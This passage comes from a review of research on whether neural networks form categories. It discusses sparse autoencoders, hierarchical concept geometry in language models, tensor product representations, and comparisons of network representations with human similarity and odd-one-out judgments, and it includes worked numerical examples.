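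Their results on a trained network hint that this matters. Cluster directions improved most over single units when similarity was judged by colour, and least when it was judged by category label. So a direction can be easier to interpret than a single unit but not correspond much more closely to a category.

Much simpler methods, such as k-means, can also find directions about as interpretable as those from sparse autoencoders. In an early layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, k-means directions had a better average interpretability score than those from the best sparse autoencoder tested (−0.0159 compared with −0.0188, where higher is better). The difference shouldn't count for much, because the scale is arbitrary and this was one layer of one network.

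In *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis (2020) took a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and expressed its activations as sums of a small number of non-negative patterns. The classes associated with each pattern often belonged to the same official superclass, although neither the training nor the method used the superclasses.

If the category is known in advance and labelled examples are available, a linear probe has a clear advantage over a sparse autoencoder. A probe for animals is trained on examples that include dogs labelled as animals, and no penalty rewards it for leaving them out. The case for sparse autoencoders is strongest when nobody knows which categories to look for. They might reveal a category such as sarcastic praise, which a researcher might never have thought to train a probe for.

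### Nested categories in language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns one category at a time. WordNet's hierarchy makes it possible to ask whether the directions in a language model are nested too. Park, Choe and colleagues studied this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They assign each category a vector in the space that the model uses to score possible next words, and derive a condition that the vectors of nested categories should meet:

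(v_bird − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal", so adding it can represent what is special about birds without changing how strongly the model represents something as an animal. Park and colleagues report that this predicted pattern holds for more than 900 WordNet categories in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

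The right angles are weaker evidence than they may seem. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the word vectors spread out equally in all directions. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, most pairs of words are then nearly at right angles. Suppose that 100 animal words have vectors of length 1 that are all exactly at right angles to each other, and that 20 of them are birds. Let v_animal be the average of all 100 and v_bird the average of the 20. Then

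v_animal · v_animal = 1/100

v_bird · v_animal = 1/100

The difference is zero for the 20 bird words, as the condition requires. It would also be zero for any other 20 of the 100 words, including a random mixture of birds, fish and dogs. The condition therefore follows largely from averaging over a subset in a space with many dimensions.

A better test uses words left out of the average. In the artificial example, a new bird word would be at right angles to v_bird, so the vector would be useless for recognizing new birds. If real bird words left out of the average point in the direction of v_bird, and other words don't, the model must have given bird words something in common.

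Even then, the nesting may not require a sophisticated model. Nava and Wyart found a similar order of distinctions in word2vec, which uses only word co-occurrence. A hierarchy in a language model's vectors could therefore mostly reflect word statistics. It would still represent categories in the sense of grouping their members together, but this possibility is a reason not to treat the hierarchy as a sign of deeper knowledge about animals.

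### Roles and fillers

Adding up one direction per item also loses information about how the items are arranged. If the representation of a sentence were the sum of one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks distinguish such sentences by combining each word, which they call a filler, with its role in the sentence.

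In a tensor product representation, every filler f and every role r has its own vector, and the pair is represented by a table of all the products of their entries, written f ⊗ r. Take (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and use (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. If we leave out the verb, the two sentences become

cats chase dogs: cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 1]

dogs chase cats: dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [0 1; 1 0]

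where the semicolon separates the rows of the table. Multiplying a table by the vector for "subject" gives (1, 0), or cats, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or dogs, for the second. In a real network, the table may also be stretched, rotated and shifted, so the full formula for the representation is

h = W(sum over pairs of f ⊗ r) + b

A category may have a different direction for each role it fills. The overlap between two filler–role pairs is the overlap between the fillers multiplied by the overlap between the roles. In the example, the roles are at right angles, so cats as a subject and cats as an object are also at right angles, even though the filler is the same. A direction found from sentences with cats as the subject would miss every cat that is an object. A sparse autoencoder might well find two directions, and a researcher would have to notice that both represent cats.

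McCoy and colleagues doubt that the simpler account can be saved by giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" unrelated directions, because there are so many combinations. With 10,000 nouns and 10 roles, a network would have to learn 100,000 separate directions instead of 10,010 vectors. They also tested their formula on new combinations. After fitting it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, they could still use it to construct representations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

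They fitted the formula to representations from seven large language models and report that it closely approximates them in all seven. In one intervention on "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to the role of object's adjective. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one, which is good evidence that it uses something like the roles they identified.

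Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found that replacing the real representation with the constructed approximation left the output correct 99.97% of the time in small networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to represent whole sentences, but only something over 60% in ordinary language models. A good deal of what ordinary language models represent may therefore lie outside the formula.

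Zhang and McCoy also derive several of the methods discussed in this report from the same formula. A linear probe for the subject, for example, amounts to multiplying by the vector that recovers the subject's filler. Probes and sparse autoencoders that they built directly from the fitted vectors performed about as well as ones trained in the usual way. The shared formula would explain why such different methods can all appear to work on the same network. But they supplied the fillers and roles themselves and used sentences with a single fixed structure, so their results are better evidence about how a network combines words than about which categories it has formed.

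## Do networks form the same categories as people?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, researchers picked a category that people already have, such as airplanes or birds, and looked for something inside a network that matched it. We learn little from a match about how the network groups everything else. For a broader comparison, researchers measure how people group a large collection of objects and calculate how well a network's groupings predict people's.

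### Four ways to measure how people group things

The simplest method is to ask people to rate the similarity of two objects on a numerical scale, then compare their ratings with the similarity between the network's representations of those objects. But people use rating scales differently, and it is often unclear in what respect they should compare the objects.

The odd-one-out task avoids the scale. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a person sees a suit, a flamingo and a car and picks the two that are most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out. A random guess matches another person's answer a third of the time. The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps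 not if the third object is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

A simple model can reproduce this. Each object has a number for "food" and a number for "drink", which are (1, 0) for the tomato, (1, 1) for milk and wine, and (0, 0) for the table. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the probability of choosing a pair is e^similarity for that pair divided by the sum of e^similarity over all three pairs.

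| Third object | Tomato and milk | Tomato and third object | Milk and third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Wine | 21% | 21% | 58% |

The similarity between the tomato and milk is 1 in both rows, but the probability of pairing them falls from 58% to 21%.

Researchers also ask people to rate how typical an item is of its category, and compare the ratings with a measure from the network, such as its output for that category. They also compare which categories people and networks learn quickly. For example, the network that predicted the features of canaries and oaks learned broad distinctions before fine ones, as children do.

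### The ceiling set by disagreement

People often disagree about which object is the odd one out, so no model can match every answer. If two thirds of people choose the flamingo, a model can match at most two thirds of the answers, by always choosing the flamingo.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives an accuracy ceiling of 66.67% for odd-one-out judgments on THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. A model with 61.7% accuracy is therefore about 85% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

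However, a model can exceed some ceilings. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, and scored models against the majority answer. They measured human agreement by comparing each person with the majority of the others. If four of five people choose the car and one chooses the suit, each of the four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth doesn't, so human agreement is 80%. A model that chooses the car scores 100%. A model that scores above this kind of ceiling predicts the majority better than a typical individual does.

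### What reweighting adds

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths review comparisons between people's similarity ratings and the representations of convolutional networks in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*. In one experiment by Peterson and colleagues, people made more than 400,000 similarity judgments about pairs of photographs from six sets of 120. The networks' similarities accounted for about half of the explainable variance (the variance not due to noise in the ratings) in five of the six sets. The networks' representations seemed to lack the broader structure of people's categories, such as a clear division between primates and other animals.

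Peterson and colleagues then gave each entry of the representation a weight, chosen to fit the human ratings:

similarity of x and y = w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + w₃x₃y₃ + …

Suppose a representation has one entry for the kind of animal and one for the background. A monkey in a forest is at (1, 2), a parrot in a forest at (−1, 2), and a monkey in a zoo at (1, −2). With both weights equal to 1, the two forest photographs have a similarity of 3 and the two monkey photographs a similarity of −3. With weights of 4 and ¼, the similarities become −3 and 3. The representations contain the same information, but the kind of animal now counts more than the background.

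On pairs of photographs left out of the fitting, the weighted similarities captured nearly all of the remaining explainable variance in most sets. The networks therefore represented most of what people used to judge similarity, but weighted it differently. This result is weaker than finding that networks and people group photographs alike, because the weights were fitted to people's ratings. A representation with thousands of entries also allows many weightings, so fitting to other ratings might have produced different groups.

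A later study by Jha and colleagues, also in the review, compressed the networks' representations to a few dimensions chosen to predict people's similarity ratings. The predictions improved quickly up to about 25 dimensions and slowly after that, so these judgments seem to depend on a small part of what the networks represent.

Part of the difference in emphasis comes from the labels. ImageNet labels a picture "dalmatian" where people would usually say "dog". When Peterson and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of label, the representations matched human similarity judgments better and formed a more human-like hierarchy.

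### Prototypes, exemplars and typical members

Psychologists have two standard models of how people use similarity to categorize. A prototype model compares a new item with the average of a category's members. An exemplar model compares it with every known member and adds up the similarities. With d for distance and β for how quickly similarity falls with distance, the scores are

prototype score = e^(−d(item, average))

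exemplar score = sum over members of e^(−β × d(item, member))

Suppose category A has members at −2 and +2 on a line, B has two members at +1, and β is 1. For a new item at +2, the prototype model gives B a higher score than A (0.37 versus 0.14). The exemplar model gives A the higher score (1.02 versus 0.74) because A has a member at that point.

Battleday and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they collected over 500,000 human categorizations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and fitted prototype and exemplar models to them. The models predicted people's answers best when they used representations from convolutional networks trained with labels. Raw pixels, hand-designed image measurements and a network trained without labels all did worse. The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice of model, since prototype and exemplar models did about equally well. Exemplar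 models have often done better in laboratory studies with simple shapes, but simulations suggest that this advantage disappears when representations have many dimensions and there are many training items.

The review describes a study by Lake and colleagues of typicality in eight ImageNet categories. The final-layer outputs of three networks correlated very highly with people's ratings of how typical new photographs were. The correlation fell steadily towards the earlier layers and disappeared in the earliest ones. The networks also seemed to do worse on categories whose ImageNet photographs were unrepresentative.

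In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) ran an exemplar model on each layer of an ImageNet network. They used 50 triplets, each with a target object, one object of the same shape and one of the same colour. In early layers, the target was closer to the object of the same colour, but from about the thirteenth layer on it was closer to the object of the same shape. Children often generalize by shape too, so whether this network resembles them depends on the layer.

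Guest and Love used the same method to study pigeons that had learned to sort heart scans into normal and abnormal. The birds did best with colour images, less well when they trained and were tested on grey images, and worst when they trained on colour images and were tested on grey ones. The lowest layers of the network reproduced this order, so the pigeons may have relied on something close to raw pixels, even though they were as accurate as trained human technicians. The evidence is modest because three conditions have only six possible orders, and the match could be a coincidence. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to infer shared features from equal accuracy.

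### Dimensions from 4.7 million choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from answers, whereas all the comparisons above start from representations. They used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments that 12,340 people made on triplets of THINGS objects, covering about 0.44% of all possible triplets, and gave the same triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, received a written description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images, received photographs.

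Du and colleagues then fitted a model like the one for the tomato and milk to each set of answers, which gave every object 66 non-negative numbers, one for each dimension. They labelled each dimension, for example as "animal-related", based on the objects with the highest values on it.

| Source of the choices | Accuracy on new choices from the same source | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
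| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

These figures measure how well 66 dimensions summarize each source's own choices, not agreement with people. The ceilings reflect how consistently each source answers repeated triplets.

Du and colleagues tested whether the dimensions contained everyday categories by assigning each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average. Accuracy was 83.4% with the dimensions from ChatGPT-3.5, 78.3% with those from Gemini and 87.1% with those from people. Guessing would give about 10%. So a model that received only text grouped objects into everyday categories almost as well as people who saw photographs. But the text descriptions came from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, and a definition often names the category, as in "a large wading bird". That may have made the task easier for ChatGPT-3.5 than for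 Gemini.

The dimensions themselves matched less closely. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 from ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 from Gemini had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. Du and colleagues report that people and both models share 38 dimensions, but they use a threshold of 0.2, and two dimensions with a correlation of 0.2 share only 4% of their variance. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked, while the models had separate ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Both models are old, so newer ones may have more of the missing visual dimensions.

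### How the answer depends on the question

Du and colleagues also tested two open models, whose representations they could examine directly. For Qwen2-VL, which takes images, similarities based on its answers correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, but those based on its image representations correlated at only 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap for Qwen2-VL could arise because the representations came from the part that processes images, whereas the answers also depended on its language part. Whatever the cause, a model's answers can resemble people's much more closely than the distances in one of its layers do.

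Answers can also vary with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) obtained similarities from a language model in three ways and measured how much of the variance in human similarities each explained:

| Task given to the model | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human pairwise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking lists of features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
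| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pairwise ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The model's pairwise ratings matched human similarity judgments much less closely than its answers on the other two tasks did, even when those judgments were also pairwise ratings. People's judgments were coherent across tasks. The paper concludes that the model lacked a coherent conceptual structure. A narrower conclusion is that the model was bad at giving numerical ratings, since its answers on the other two tasks agreed fairly well with all three human measures. Either way, a high score on a single task does not establish that a model groups things as people do.

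*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the representations of the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. Accuracy stayed below the ceiling of 67.67%. People chose from pictures, so the model may have lacked visual details that influenced their choices.

### Training image models on human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that image models agree with people about small differences but lack the broader organization of human categories. To test this, they collected the Levels judgments, in which 473 people judged triplets of images. Each triplet showed three things of the same kind, three of broadly different kinds, or two of one kind and one of another.

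They then trained models to match human similarity in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to people's choices on THINGS. This "teacher" reached the 61.7% mentioned above.
2. They grouped ImageNet photographs by clustering the teacher's representations, drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher considered each possible choice.
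3. They trained other image models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The table gives the range of accuracies on Levels across models.

| Type of triplet | Before | After | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different kinds | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All of the same kind | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

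A vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels has the lowest score in the first row, 36.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Yet classifiers trained with labels scored close to the ceiling or better in the last row. Such a network can distinguish lizards from lemons very well without placing lizards any closer to dogs than to lemons. Neural collapse would have this effect, but Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether it was the cause. They found that before the additional training, this transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

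The trained models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broadly different triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it.

The new groupings also helped with other tasks. When the models had to learn a class from a single labelled photograph, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

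The image models learned much of the human hierarchy from training targets supplied by a teacher that human judgments had shaped, so these results don't show that the models would have developed it by themselves. Still, a linear transformation of SigLIP's representations was enough to produce the teacher, so those representations must already have contained much of the necessary information. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human similarity judgments contain contradictions and vary between individuals and cultures, so matching the average person may not always be desirable.

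### Compact categories and detailed ones

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people, using data from classic categorization experiments by Rosch and others. The models' category boundaries broadly matched people's, but the models did less well on finer distinctions, such as which members of a category are most typical.

The paper's method, the information bottleneck, treats a set of categories as a compromise between brevity and detail. Suppose four birds differ only in size, with values of 0, 1, 9 and 10. Putting each bird in a category and remembering only the category's average size gives:

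| Categories | Bits to name a bird's category | Average squared error in size |
|---|---|---|
| One for all four | 0 | 20.5 |
| Small birds and large birds | 1 | 0.25 |
| One for each bird | 2 | 0 |

If the goal is to minimize the number of bits plus a tenth of the error, two categories are best. Giving the error a hundred times as much weight makes it better to have a separate category for each bird.

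*From Tokens to Thoughts* finds that language models compress aggressively, while people keep details that look inefficient by this measure. People may need those details for other purposes. For example, someone who wants to keep a bird, cook it or avoid being bitten by it needs to know more than its category. The lower efficiency therefore doesn't mean that people's categories are worse.

### Are the same categories easy to learn?

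Psychologists have long known that people learn a category more quickly if it depends on one feature (filtration) than if they have to combine two (condensation). Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, tested whether networks do the same. Their simpler stimuli were eight rectangles, each with one of four heights and a line inside at one of four positions. Either height or position alone determined the category in the filtration task, while the condensation task required both.

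As expected, people learned the filtration task faster. A network with one hidden layer learned both equally fast, as earlier researchers had found. A calculation with a single logistic unit suggests one reason. The network's input had a separate unit for each height and each position. Suppose the eight rectangles form a ring on the four-by-four grid of heights and positions, so that each height and each position occurs twice. If the weights start at zero, one step of size 1 gives:

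| Task | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtration | +⅛ | +⅛ | −⅛ | −⅛ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condensation | +⅛ | 0 | 0 | −⅛ | +⅛ | 0 | 0 | −⅛ |

Every rectangle activates one height unit and one position unit, and in both tasks its total comes to ⅛ or −⅛, so the unit learns both tasks at exactly the same speed. To a person, the condensation task involves two features instead of one, but with this code both tasks involve four inputs. The code can't be the whole explanation, because earlier researchers got the same result with other codes.

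When Hanson and colleagues added a second hidden layer with three units, the network learned the filtration task faster than the condensation task, as people do. But it needed 2,000 training trials, compared with 50 for the shallower network. Its accuracy also stayed near chance for a long time before rising, whereas people began to improve at once.

With photographs of computer-generated faces, both shallow and deep networks learned the filtration task faster than the condensation task, and at about the same speed as people. But the tasks differed in more than the number of relevant features. In the filtration task, all the faces in a category were variations on one original face. The average correlation between faces, based on people's similarity ratings, was 0.89 within categories and 0.32 between them. In the condensation task, each category mixed variations on two originals, and the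 correlations were 0.65 and 0.42. Almost any learner would find the filtration categories easier to separate, so the result is weak evidence that networks share the human tendency to attend to few features.

### The same choices from different features

One possible explanation for why networks and people agree is that the categories come from the world rather than from the learner. Animals move, eat and have eyes, and texts about them use similar words, so any system that learns these correlations should group animals together. This would explain why ChatGPT-3.5 recovered most of the 18 everyday categories without any photographs, and why even word2vec separates plants from animals.

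But correlations in the data do not guarantee human-like categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to reflect what people encounter in everyday life, and these networks matched human similarity judgments very poorly. So either the way a network learns also matters, or people rely on experience that photographs don't contain.

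Networks and people may also make the same choices for different reasons. Broad categories such as animals have many features that tend to occur together, so learners that use different features can still be expected to agree. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using ratings from 829 people. In this study, models trained only on language matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them.

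Du and colleagues found some triplets in which people chose by colour, such as red, while ChatGPT-3.5 chose by meaning, such as "protective". Given a fire extinguisher, a fire engine and a saucer, someone who goes by colour and someone who goes by purpose would both pick the saucer as the odd one out. Given a fire extinguisher, a tomato and a white smoke alarm, the first person would pick the smoke alarm and the second the tomato. If only one triplet in ten is like the second one, the two people would agree 90% of the time, and a researcher could easily mistake their disagreements for noise.

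Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people about cases in which a model trained on human-like similarities and a control model gave different answers. Every participant agreed more often with the trained model. This is stronger evidence than a high average score, because the test left out the easy cases on which both models agreed. Testing whether the trained model also uses the same features as people would require triplets in which different features point to different answers, like the one with the tomato and the smoke alarm.
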